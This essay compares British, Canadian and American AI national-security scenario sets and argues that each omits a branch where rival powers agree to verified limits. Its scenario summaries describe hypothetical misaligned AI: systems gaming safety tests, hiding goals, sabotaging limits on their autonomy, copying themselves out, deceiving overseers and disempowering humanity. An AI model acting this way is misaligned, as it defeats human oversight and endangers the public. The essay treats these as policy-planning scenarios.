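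| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Authoritarian states sell AI abroad and use it for spying. Democracies may agree among themselves, but not with other blocs |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | Governments and companies make some progress on safety measures but disagree about the newest systems |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | Countries grow more willing to collaborate as climate change worsens and AI does some harm |

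AI Disappoints, the scenario with the weakest AI, has the highest cooperation score. Investors have moved on to fusion energy and quantum computing, most jobs are unaffected, and rivals have much less to fight over or to limit, so the scenario shows defense planners how countries might cooperate when little is at stake. The office notes that slow progress could make global consensus on regulation easier to reach, but could also lead policymakers to neglect the subject.

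Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge is more relevant to mutual restraint. A large company launches a system that it describes as AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators suspect that it may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. The Government Office for Science asks readers how fear of a catastrophe could lead to "global action on control of advanced AI systems", and how people could pause the use of such a system after coming to depend on it. In the scenario, governments disagree and progress is slow. A branch in which they cooperated would have given officials a possible answer to the first question to examine.

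### Why the first set has no favorable future

The office says it avoided scenarios that are "largely benign or favourable" because it wanted futures that would stretch government strategy and feel uncomfortable in places. It also followed the policy-off rule and left out new action by the British government. Most of the experts it consulted believed that controlling the risks of AI would require intervention, so futures without it were bound to be troubled. The office adds that better futures are possible and that the harms it describes aren't inevitable.

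This reasoning probably explains why the scenarios omit the cooperative combination, even though it fits the experts' tables so well. A world with safe, widely used AI and friendly governments is benign almost by definition. But cooperative futures need not be benign. A treaty that opened military data centers to foreign inspectors would challenge a defense ministry at least as much as another arms race.

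The office's explanation for leaving out more favorable futures also goes further than the policy-off rule requires. The rule covers the British government, but the office says these futures would need government action "at both national and international level". That wording also covers a treaty between the United States and China, which could come about without any new British policy. Foreign governments act freely elsewhere in the scenarios, racing for better AI and building up their own chip industries.

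Instead of a favorable scenario, the office provides a separate vision of a positive AI future, with benefits such as higher productivity, personalized public services, faster medical research and less loneliness. It contains almost nothing about how rival powers get along. Unlike each of the five scenarios, it has no narrative, scores, list of turning points or discussion of policy.

Officials can use the vision for backcasting, in which they choose the future they want and work backward to find the steps that would lead to it. The office's guidance puts stronger international collaboration first among the features of a better future. The five ready-made scenarios describe troubled futures, so a team that wants to examine a better one in detail has to write its own scenario.

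A small public consultation offers some evidence that this imbalance affects readers. Researchers showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. Facilitators reminded them throughout that the scenarios were negative by design, not because better futures were implausible. Participants still found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, and the Government Office for Science thinks the design of the scenarios probably contributed. Participants had already voiced more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the design can't have been the only cause.

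### The 2026 set and its lower ceiling

For the 2026 set, the office kept the first five axes, renaming some, and added a sixth for worker displacement. It also made balance between risks and opportunities one of its principles, and wrote a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to provide some of that balance. The other four scenarios update earlier ones.

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | What happens | Closest earlier scenario and its cooperation score |
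|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Progress slows, and AI causes less disruption than people expected | AI Disappoints, 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Freely downloadable AI nearly catches up with the best, and the world splits into American and Chinese spheres | AI "Wild West", 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Progress continues, workers adapt, and international standards keep most systems secure | None |
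| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two American companies dominate, and many office workers lose their jobs | AI Disrupts the Workforce, 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | AI surpasses experts during an arms race, and the leading system secretly resists human control | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, 2 |

The scale has changed since the first set of scenarios, so the 5 for Augmented Growth does not necessarily represent a large advance. The scenario receives this top score because nations agree on shared standards for governing AI and supply chains are relatively stable. Even at this score, according to the Government Office for Science, "strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persists". The office says the two ends of each scale mark the range of plausible outcomes for 2030, not the most extreme outcomes imaginable.

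The scale stops short of verified limits on AI, a mutual pause and joint development, so an official who builds a new scenario with cooperation set to its maximum will get none of them. Under the older definition, countries at the high end shared resources and experienced less conflict, which could describe a joint project or a treaty, but no scenario in the first set came near that end. The office has since lowered the top of the scale and placed a scenario there.

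None of the ten scenarios in the British government's two sets includes an agreed slowdown, although the government was aware of the idea of a pause. The first set mentions the open letter of March 2023 in which AI experts and entrepreneurs called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also lists the pace of development among the trade-offs policymakers will have to consider, and notes that many people want to slow down so that regulators can catch up.

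There are good reasons to doubt that governments will reach such an agreement by 2030. The 2026 scenarios covered less than five years, and arms control agreements can take years to negotiate. The office also notes that global tensions have risen and that Britain and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration of the 2025 AI summit. These facts affect how likely a deal is, but the office doesn't try to estimate that likelihood. It is bolder about technology. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and a deceptive system controls critical infrastructure. A reader could reasonably find a limited agreement between two frightened governments no harder to believe than that.

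The lower ceiling also affects the office's conclusions. One key finding is that global competition will continue, with spheres of influence led by the United States and China. The office presents its findings as patterns that recur across most or all of the scenarios, but competition was certain to recur because it persists even at the highest cooperation score. The scenarios therefore provide no independent support for the finding, though it may still be right, and the office also bases it on research and consultation.

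### What the scores measure

The cooperation axis combines agreements on AI, the level of conflict in the world, and the state of supply chains into a single number. Readers therefore can't tell which of the three accounts for a given score.

The Government Office for Science gives the Slow Burn scenario a 3, although the passage on cooperation describes no agreement. Governments increasingly use trade controls to restrict the inputs to AI, and states launch frequent cyberattacks. Tensions stay manageable because AI has strengthened defenses. Slow Burn's predecessor, AI Disappoints, received the same score but described a growing willingness to collaborate.

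Transformation Economy and Take-Off both score 1, though they have little in common diplomatically. In Take-Off, the arms race is as tense as the Cold War. The cooperation passage in Transformation Economy is mostly about countries like Britain, which depend on foreign technology and have little leverage in trade negotiations, and it doesn't mention an arms race or a war.

Combining agreement and peace in one axis also makes arms control hard to place, because enemies need it most. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear arms in 1972, they were still hostile and still improving their weapons. The first British set paired high cooperation with low conflict, so such an agreement would have belonged at both ends of the axis. The 2026 definition handles this better because it allows for countries that compete militarily and still agree on rules.

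### Augmented Growth

By 2030 in this scenario, AI performs as well as an average person on most cognitive tasks and can automate most remote work. The economy booms. Unemployment stays stable because companies use AI to produce more instead of cutting their workforces drastically, and humans still supervise most tasks. Several American companies develop the leading systems, and the US government influences them without taking full ownership.

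Cooperation begins when dangerous accidents and misuse push governments to act and developers to make real progress on safety. Allies, including the European Union and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States), establish shared safety standards for the most capable systems. Countries only partly comply with broader international baselines. Shared red lines require humans to stay involved in most military uses of AI.

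The arrangement is under strain because countries still fear losing a strategic advantage, nobody can easily confirm who is complying, and suspicion is growing that some countries are subverting the rules. Looking ahead to 2040, the office warns that dangerous systems could spread because the safety measures are hard to enforce worldwide.

Allied cooperation is the firmest part of this regime. The narrative never mentions China, which is the most important gap for a defense planner, because readers can't tell whether America's main rival has accepted the baselines, broken them or stayed outside. The military red lines come closer to mutual restraint, since they restrict what armed forces may do and appear to extend beyond the allies. But they limit the use of AI, not its development, and cover only "most applications". The office also doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance, which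 would be hard because a drone that waits for a human decision may look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

Even so, the scenario is more useful for planning than RAND's Corked Bottle, in which both superpowers cheat from the start. In Augmented Growth the cheating is only suspected, and the standards do some good while suspicion grows. Officials can use it to plan for running an imperfect agreement, the kind governments usually have, by asking how Britain would detect a violation, how much evidence it would need before accusing anyone, and whether it should keep to the rules if others don't.

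The title refers to work and the economy, so it doesn't portray cooperation as good or bad, but readers also can't tell from it that this is the cooperative branch.

Augmented Growth's cooperation score is slightly uncertain, because the text gives it as 5 but the description of the accompanying chart puts it at around 4. This may just be loose wording, since Slow Burn's security score has a similar mismatch, with 4 in the text and around 5 in the chart description. A 4 would arguably suit the Augmented Growth scenario better, because the strongest standards apply among allies and compliance with the rest is partial. With either score, Augmented Growth is the most cooperative of the ten scenarios.

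### Does stronger AI bring more rivalry?

The 2026 set has its own tables of how the axes influence one another. Like the earlier tables, they pair higher capability with lower cooperation, on the grounds that better AI drives arms races, "as we see today". But the Government Office for Science now adds that highly capable systems could also mobilize cooperation, as could poor security.

The scenarios reflect this only in the middle of the capability scale. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but their cooperation scores are 5 and 1, the two ends of the scale. The three scenarios across the two sets that score 5 for capability have cooperation scores of 1, 2 and 1. Officials who want to prepare for the most powerful AI therefore have only scenarios in which countries fail to cooperate.

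The Take-Off scenario shows why the office expects rivalry. The leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems, and China, close behind, has nationalized its AI sector. A small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless" against cyberattacks, so states take more risks to avoid falling behind. This is the strongest argument for linking capability with rivalry, because the more decisive an advantage would be, the more a country gains by secretly breaking an agreement and the more it loses if the other side does so first.

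But the scenario also contains a shared danger. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, sabotages work that might limit its autonomy and has gained control of critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. If the system escaped control, it would endanger China as well as the United States, and Americans would gain little from winning the race. The US naval officers of 1971 expected a shared danger of this kind to help bring about an arms agreement.

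In Take-Off, people don't cooperate in response to the danger because they fail to recognize it. The system is skilled at deception, each incident looks isolated, and the pressure of the race gives officials a reason to dismiss their doubts. This is believable, but people could also have recognized the danger. A companion scenario could keep the same technology and have investigators confirm that the memo is accurate. Washington would then have to decide whether to show Beijing the evidence, and both governments would have to consider what they could stop and how they could verify it.

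The structure of the industry in Take-Off might make cooperation easier. In the first set, experts judged that countries could cooperate more easily when access to AI was tightly controlled, and the 2026 tables also link wider spread of AI to less cooperation. Take-Off has one government-backed partnership in the United States and one nationalized industry in China, so each government would have far fewer developers to restrain than if there were hundreds of independent laboratories. By the office's own reasoning, this concentration favors agreement, but the score reflects only the feature of this future that favors rivalry.

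### What the policy-off rule gains and what it costs

The rule gives departments a policy-off baseline for judging new policies. For example, a department that wants to know whether licensing AI developers would reduce cyberattacks needs a scenario without licensing for comparison. The rule also lets departments with different plans use the same scenarios, and it discourages them from assuming that someone else in government has already solved the problem. The Government Office for Science treats the rule as a device rather than a prediction, and acknowledges that Britain is very unlikely to do nothing before 2030.

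The rule works well for domestic measures such as retraining workers, because officials can estimate their effects by adding them to a scenario. International cooperation is harder to add because it depends on how other governments respond, and their response would change the scenario. A team that inserts a treaty into Take-Off has to write a new scenario, deciding whether the arms race continues, whether China still hides its progress and what happens to the American partnership.

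The AI 2030 scenarios show especially clearly what officials lose when scenarios leave out successful cooperation. In discussing each of the five futures, the Government Office for Science calls greater global cooperation a "low regret" action, meaning one worth taking whichever future arrives. In one, Britain can't manage the harm from open-source AI alone because the technology crosses borders. In another, economic competition will make agreement harder, so the office advises governments to set up cooperative arrangements before AI has large economic effects. Yet none of the five scenarios shows what happens if the advice succeeds. Officials can use them to test whether a proposal would survive in a hostile world, but not to examine what a successful agreement would require of Britain. The government's call in November 2026 for an international compact on human control of AI raises that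 question.

The policy-off convention applies only to Britain. In Take-Off, the American and Chinese governments make drastic policy changes without breaking it, and they could also sign a bilateral limit on AI. The convention therefore can't explain why neither set of scenarios contains such a deal. Augmented Growth already stretches the convention, because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and so must have helped establish the shared standards. If the office can treat those standards as background, it could treat a wider agreement the same way.

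The method allows for unexpected cooperation. Besides testing plans against the scenarios, the office advises officials to consider shocks, events that seem unlikely but would have large effects. One example, which appears in both sets, is that everyone comes to support common industry safety standards. It occupies one cell of a table, with no account of how the standards came about or what they would require. The first set also describes "wildcards", more radical possibilities for each axis. The two for geopolitics are a world of bitter economic competition and a world in which technology companies rival states. Neither the shocks nor the wildcards include a verified treaty, although one would have fitted either list.

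Departments can also write their own versions. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the 2026 scenarios, including Augmented Growth, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI specialists. It reinterpreted the cooperation axis as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. That makes sense for a health service, but it largely leaves out relations between the United States and China. The Ministry of Defence could instead make the international cooperation in Augmented Growth more specific by stating whether China has signed, what the inspectors may see and what Britain does when it suspects a violation.

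## Canada's AI national security scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think rival powers will probably have to cooperate to stay safe, but none of the five scenarios in their *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) shows such cooperation. Canadian security and intelligence officials worked through the scenarios with AI researchers and industry representatives at a one-day meeting of about 30 people in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an Ontario think tank, ran the exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The results were published about a year later, in March according to a blog post, flyingpenguin's *The AI Crisis Is the Governance* (2026).

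The published scenarios are adapted from a background paper that participants received before the workshop. At the workshop, breakout groups discussed what each scenario would mean for national security. The scenarios therefore mainly reflect their authors' choices, and an appendix records how participants reacted to them.

Duncan Cass-Beggs heads CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which exists to advance international governance of AI. The Canadian scenario set still has no cooperative branch, which suggests that a security mission like RAND's is not the only reason scenario sets omit them.

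### Thirty combinations without a diplomatic axis

The scenarios combine three variables. The first is how far AI capabilities advance by 2030: they could stall, plateau, continue to progress fast, accelerate to AGI, or grow exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds human abilities at most or all cognitive tasks. The second is whether people can reliably control the systems. The third is whether the frontier has many actors, two or a few, or only one. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations.

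None of the three variables concerns relations between countries. The paper lists the geopolitical context among many other variables, such as pandemics and trade crises, that it mostly leaves out and that readers may vary for themselves. No combination in the Canadian grid is cooperative or competitive by definition, whereas half the combinations in the first British set were cooperative before any were removed. A "bipolar" world has two leading AI projects, for example one in the United States and one in China, and the two countries could be racing or inspecting each other's data centers. The paper introduces the rivalry when it turns this combination into a story called Hypercompetition.

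Canada's AI national security scenarios use combinations chosen to reveal new and neglected problems for national security, with a preference for the more extreme ones. They skip AGI as a separate stage because superintelligence is expected to follow almost immediately. They treat a plateau and fast progress as nearly interchangeable, since nobody could be confident that a plateau would last. They make an exception, in parentheses, for a plateau that policy imposes and guarantees, but this world with an enforced limit on AI has no scenario of its own.

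| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Recommended international action |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Stall** | AI is only slightly more capable than in 2026, but it is more reliable and people use it almost everywhere. Economies grow, and malicious actors become better at cyber and biological attacks. | Stronger rules on autonomous weapons |
| **Precarious Precipice** | AI matches or outperforms people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI, and a breakthrough could come at any time. Countries that adopt AI quickly overtake others, though hasty adoption causes serious accidents. | Limits on automation if needed, and a way to slow or pause work on AGI |
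| **Hypercompetition** | Two or more actors control superintelligent systems of similar strength. They are either the American and Chinese governments or five private companies, and their rivalry could lead to a catastrophic war. | Cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
| **Hyperpower** | One government or company controls the only superintelligence and uses it to hold back competitors. A small faction could use the system to establish a permanent tyranny. | International checks on whoever controls the system |
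| **Rogue ASI** | Reckless developers beat cautious ones to superintelligence and can't control it. The system pretends to serve people until it no longer needs them, then destroys or disempowers humanity. | Cooperation to prevent anyone from building such a system |

### Cooperation in the recommendations and footnotes

The recommendations cover all four forms of cooperation, including with rivals. They include arms control agreements among the leading AI powers, common reliability standards for critical sectors, and a worldwide halt to work on AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable. They also include exploring joint control of the most powerful system. Two of these proposals come close to being scenario branches.

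Near the end of Precarious Precipice, more and more people want governments to keep existing AI but prevent AGI. The story stops before any government responds, but two footnotes describe what might happen if governments agreed to a mutual pause. They would conclude that AGI was too dangerous to permit until they had assurances about control and security, and they would apply the same restrictions everywhere. The paper predicts that such a ban would be hard to maintain, but that if it held, the world could be "highly prosperous while significantly less precarious" than in the main scenario.

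These few sentences explain who takes part, why they act and how the scenario might end, but not how governments would check compliance or what would persuade the United States and China to join. They still present mutual restraint more favorably than any of RAND's eight futures or the ten British ones does.

In a one-line variant of Hyperpower, several governments jointly control a single superintelligence through an international organization. A footnote gives the reasoning. A faction that controlled both the superintelligence and a country's army could overpower the courts, legislature and other domestic checks, even in an established democracy. The only reliable check might therefore be an organization whose members include rival military superpowers, each able to retaliate if another tried to seize the system. The members would not need to trust one another, because their separate armies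 would provide the safeguard. According to the paper, the organization would also need protection against takeover by an international faction.

Joint control is as hard to classify here as it was in RAND's grid. The Hyperpower scenario includes it because there is only one superintelligence, but the scenario's main danger is tyranny, which joint control is supposed to prevent. The workshop groups discussed either the United States or China controlling the only superintelligence, but the appendix records no discussion of joint control.

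Hypercompetition also allows for peace between the two superpowers. Neither can confidently defeat the other without risking serious retaliation, and their AI systems might advise them that coexistence is in both their interests. The paper describes this as a possible "stable duopoly". It rests on deterrence, since neither side agrees to limit anything.

The most specific account of an agreement came from the group of participants that discussed an American superintelligence. They imagined the controlling country signing a deal with its adversary, pretending to destroy the system, and secretly continuing to use it. In the closing session, one participant said that mutual disarmament "will not happen". The group on Rogue ASI was more hopeful, because everyone has a reason to avoid extinction. It prioritized preventing the scenario through international agreements, and some members suggested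 using less capable AI agents to monitor compliance, so that verification would depend less on cooperation between hostile states. The footnotes on a global ban do not include this kind of detail.

### Why a recommendation can't replace a branch

To test a plan, officials need a scenario branch that describes the world after governments have carried out a recommendation, including the costs, side effects and new disputes. The recommendation itself covers only what a government should do.

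According to *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (da Mota, 2026), Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 treats sovereignty as an industrial question about computing power, chips, models and data centers. Officials could test that strategy against the Hyperpower scenario by asking how much Canadian data centers would matter if a foreign company controlled the only superintelligence. To test it against a global ban, they would need to know which systems remained legal and who could inspect the data centers, which the recommendation to prevent AGI doesn't specify.

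Some recommendations may also conflict with each other. The authors classify wide access to computing power as a "no regrets" policy, similar to the "low regret" actions in the first British set. Under a global ban, however, spreading computing power across many owners could make secret development harder to detect. Antitrust measures, which the authors recommend to prevent one actor from gaining control, could leave inspectors with more developers to watch. These policies may still be worthwhile, but officials can't assume they would carry no regrets under a global ban, since nobody has described that future.

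The advice on preventing war has a similar problem. It recommends arms control agreements and, in the same paragraph, protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". It cites a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. That proposal is for a world without stronger cooperation. If a treaty were in force, one side might regard a cyberattack on a suspected secret project as enforcement, while the other regarded it as a violation. If the scenarios included a branch with a treaty, officials would have to decide before a crisis how to classify such an attack.

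Agreements also need maintenance. The paper recommends limiting AI in decisions such as launching nuclear missiles, but it doesn't discuss the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The blog flyingpenguin complains that this agreement has no institutional successor. Scenario writers could explore what would sustain the agreement after both leaders left office.

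The scenario report describes itself as a starting point, and a one-day workshop could cover only so much. Its authors have also developed proposals for cooperation elsewhere. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for speeding up international cooperation, and the scenario report cites it as an example of the kind of binding agreement that might prevent a rogue superintelligence. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) examines how to design a shared laboratory. It appeared between the workshop and the scenario report, so the authors had material for a cooperative branch by the time the report was published.

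### Plausibility isn't the reason for the gap

Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside the question of which future is most likely. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, but they consider a stall unlikely and call its near-absence of progress over five years "highly unrealistic". They also think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, especially one that arrives by 2030. They urge governments to prepare for AGI and superintelligence, arguing that even a five percent chance within five years would be too serious to ignore.

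The only one of these comments that concerns cooperation is the warning that a global ban would be hard to maintain. The paper selects policies for their potential effectiveness and doesn't exclude those that seem politically infeasible today. It argues that political limits can shift suddenly, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This implies that a deal might become possible, but the paper doesn't indicate how likely that is.

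Three of the five scenarios rest on assumptions that the authors doubt, so low plausibility can't explain why none of them includes an international ban. AI Stall assumes that progress almost stops, and Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both assume that people can control a superintelligence. The authors included controllable superintelligence partly because some companies and policymakers hope for it. They could have included an international ban for the same reason, since they recommend one themselves.

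The better explanation is that the scenarios were chosen to reveal risks, and cooperation was then offered as the remedy. This resembles the British policy-off rule but excludes more, because it leaves out successful agreements by any government. The omission is as selective as in the British Take-Off scenario. In one version of Hypercompetition, the American and Chinese governments merge their countries' AI companies and put them under state control, but they never sign a treaty.

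### A middle power's case for cooperation

Canada doesn't expect to win a race to AGI, and the paper argues for cooperation differently from Pavel and colleagues at RAND, presenting it as a way for every country, including those without leading AI companies, to protect its own security. It treats American and Chinese control of the only superintelligence as two versions of the same dangerous scenario, whereas RAND's grid puts American and Chinese dominance under opposite outcomes. If the leading powers refuse to cooperate, the paper calls for other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, instead advises the United States and its allies to prepare to compete with China and cooperate "where possible".

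The workshop participants were less even-handed. The group that discussed Chinese control identified no benefits, and some of its members called Chinese control the worst thing that could happen. Several participants described the United States as Canada's ally and thought shared values would reduce the danger if a Western democracy developed advanced AI first. When someone said that American politics might change the alliance, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side. But the group that discussed American control saw nuclear war as the main risk, and its recommendations included sanctions on whoever owned the system.

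The text suggests that a middle power has a distinctive reason to want cooperation, but it includes no cooperative branch, and its participants aren't neutral between the superpowers. That reason may also reflect CIGI's mission as much as Canada's position. The scenario narratives never mention Canada, so officials can't learn from them what Canada could offer in a negotiation or might have to give up.

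Cass-Beggs took up Canada's role in a talk in Toronto after the report appeared. According to the event page, Trajectory Labs' *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, Canada lacks direct influence over the AI developments that may affect it most, and Cass-Beggs proposes a coalition of willing middle powers and others to lead efforts to address global risks. By August 2026, da Mota had turned to a different problem in a short essay on Canada's control over its own knowledge and the human judgment needed to verify it. In the same collection, the foresight specialist Balkan Devlen cites the Ottawa workshop and argues that Canada should shape the rules for AGI precisely because it won't build the technology. A scenario about Cass-Beggs's coalition would have to specify which countries joined, what they could offer or withhold, and whether Washington and Beijing eventually signed.

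## The "eight worlds" of Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) sorts possible futures into eight worlds and advises Washington on each. For two of them, it discusses an agreement with China to limit AI, but none of the eight assumes such an agreement from the start. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025 and has tried to negotiate with China over AI. Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, had built AI systems for the US government. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay on January 27, 2026, and the website Kritik Bakis reposted the full text a month later.

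Sullivan and Feldman want to expose the assumptions behind confident policy advice. People who would spend heavily on the most advanced AI assume that rivals will struggle to copy a breakthrough, while people who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. If the assumption behind its strategy is wrong, the United States will waste money and could lose its lead.

### Three questions

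The worlds come from three questions, each with two answers:

- **Will AI reach superintelligence?** It may come to far outpace humans and keep improving itself. Or it may stay "bounded and jagged", excelling at tasks such as math and coding, struggling with judgment, and eventually hitting limits.
- **Is catching up easy?** Rivals may copy a breakthrough quickly through espionage, stolen models or distillation, which means training a weaker system to imitate a stronger one. Copying is hard if the breakthrough depends on special hardware, data and expertise.
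- **Is China racing?** Beijing may be trying to build the most advanced AI, or it may concentrate on using and spreading existing technology and expect to imitate American advances later.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and Sullivan and Feldman write up all of them, so any missing future was excluded when they chose the questions. The British team cut 32 combinations to five, so a cooperative future could be lost at several stages.

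| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, and manage shared risks with China |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the American lead, build a democratic AI order, and slow down where safety requires it |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively, strengthen defenses, and work with allies and China to keep the technology from reckless actors |
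| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defenses and safeguards |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research and industry for the long term, and adopt AI quickly |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead to improve safety and spread prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Innovate as fast as China and finance the spread of American systems abroad |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

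Sullivan and Feldman say officials should choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous ones. They favor policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. They also want the government to have a plan ready for every world, the National Security Council to test American policy against these worlds, and the intelligence agencies to watch for movement along the three axes.

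### Positions in a contest

The questions about catching up and China's strategy describe countries in terms of who is ahead, how fast the others can follow, and whether they are trying to. The superintelligence question is about technology, but it mainly determines how much the leader stands to win. Every combination of answers therefore describes some sort of contest, in which an agreement can appear only as a move the players might make.

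Other scenarios use similar axes. RAND sorted futures by who gains power, and the Center for a New American Security asks who gets AGI first. The futures in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, by the American AI company Anthropic, differ in whether democracies keep their lead.

Suppose the United States and China agree by treaty to stop short of superintelligence, and inspectors confirm that both have stopped. Suppose also that superintelligence is still achievable and that catching up is hard. Because China isn't racing, the nearest match among the eight worlds is World Two. For that world, Sullivan and Feldman advise Washington to keep research spending high enough to reach superintelligence, which would break the treaty. They also warn that China would probably start racing overnight if Washington succeeded.

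The mismatch arises because "not racing" covers only one motive. In the essay, a China that isn't racing saves its money for adoption and imitation, and may occasionally release a large model to spur the United States into concentrating on the frontier. A China that had stopped because the Americans had stopped would be in the same position on the axis, though it would call for a very different policy. The grid also leaves out whether the United States is racing, since Sullivan and Feldman treat that as Washington's choice, so restraint by one side looks the same as restraint by both.

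### What the essay advises on China

Sullivan and Feldman discuss a joint limit only where superintelligence is achievable and China is racing toward it. In World One, where catching up is hard, they argue that the United States and China both have an interest in not losing control of the technology. One "plausible move" is an agreement that limits development while each side builds safety systems that can keep pace. They expect it to be fragile because the two governments distrust each other, verification is difficult, and a cheater could gain a lot by racing ahead. If both countries reach superintelligence anyway, Sullivan and Feldman write, they will need guardrails and communication, and will have to keep it from rogue states and nonstate groups.

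The same world might call for a Manhattan Project with secrecy more typical of military programs, which would make an agreement harder to verify. Sullivan and Feldman don't explain whether mobilization or negotiation should come first. They would have had to choose if one of their worlds had begun with a treaty in force.

In World Three, by contrast, breakthroughs are easy to copy. Sullivan and Feldman still think a restraint agreement would be difficult to enforce, but they expect the danger of superintelligence spreading everywhere to make a deal more viable. Easy copying could also reduce the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret breakthrough is worth one unit of advantage a month until the other side copies it, and the cheater loses 10 units when the agreement collapses. Cheating gains 24 units and is worthwhile if copying takes two years, but it gains only 3 if copying takes three months.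 This calculation ignores the difficulty of watching more developers. It also ignores Sullivan and Feldman's point that an early start could matter even more if progress compounds.

In the worlds where China isn't racing, Sullivan and Feldman discuss only unilateral restraint. In World Two, the United States can slow its own work so that safety keeps up. In World Four, the case for holding back is "somewhat more compelling" because others would quickly copy an American superintelligence. But Sullivan and Feldman worry that China could race in secret. They don't suggest mutual inspection, although it is the obvious remedy and a country with no plans to race would give up little by accepting it.

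Sullivan and Feldman propose no arrangement with China in the four worlds without superintelligence, though they mention the danger of AI misuse in biological, cyber and military applications. Yet *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), published two weeks before the essay, called for sustained, senior-level diplomacy between the two countries. Sullivan's reasons included terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, military systems that start a war by accident, and automated trading that crashes the markets. None of these requires superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman therefore more likely left out an arrangement because the essay focuses on competition, or for lack of space, than because they believe talks would be pointless in those worlds.

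### Advantage and safety as goals

Sullivan and Feldman define success mainly as American strength, with safety as a condition. They want the United States to manage AI's risks responsibly while using it to strengthen national security, broad prosperity and democratic values, help with problems such as disease and climate change, and "sustain and extend" American advantages over China. A verified cap on AI might sustain an American lead by freezing both countries in place, but it would stop the United States from extending it. Sullivan and Feldman don't indicate how much of the lead they would give up for a lower risk of catastrophe, which an American negotiator would need to know first.

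Sullivan later gave cooperation a larger place. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) calls the idea of a race to a finish line misleading and makes stability and cooperation with China a core pillar of American strategy. He had already told the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* in 2025 that he expected no end state in which one side simply wins. He also argues that greater technological strength will give the United States more leverage to secure agreements on risk. That may be right, but Beijing could conclude that any deal offered from a position of strength would keep it in second place.

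The essay seems to have drawn no formal published reply. The closest thing is a February 2026 interview, Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S*, in which the journalist Walter Isaacson asked whether AI would need something like the nuclear arms talks. Sullivan was much firmer than the essay. He said the United States and China would "absolutely" hold talks as serious, technical and sustained as those of the Cold War, and urged Presidents Trump and Xi to set their teams to work that year. He also wanted a new international institution for AI safety that would include companies and civil society alongside governments. Isaacson didn't ask why the essay describes no world in which such talks succeed, though someone who considers them inevitable has good reason to include one.

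### Would a willing China be a fact or a choice?

Leaving Washington's own decisions off the axes is sound because a strategist tests a plan against conditions that the plan can't set. Washington mostly has to find out whether superintelligence is possible, whether rivals can copy it and what Beijing wants. If "the United States and China cooperate" were one end of an axis, that outcome would depend partly on an American decision, and officials might wait for cooperation when they should be deciding whether to offer it. The British policy-off rule guards against a similar mistake.

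This argument doesn't cover China's side of an agreement. An axis could represent whether China would accept a verifiable limit, and keep to it, if the United States accepted the same one. That is as much a fact about China as whether it is racing, and Sullivan himself has treated it as one. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he told a Harvard forum in October that he didn't think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", though he expected some kind of diplomacy to be unavoidable.

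A small change would be to give the China question three answers: China races regardless, China imitates, or China holds back if the United States does. That would make 12 worlds (2 × 2 × 3), four of which have a China open to mutual restraint. Adding a fourth yes-or-no question instead would make 16, which is too many for a short essay. The third answer is worth adding because it changes the advice. A crash program in World One is easier to defend if China is certain to cheat, but if China would keep an agreement, the program could destroy the best chance of getting one.

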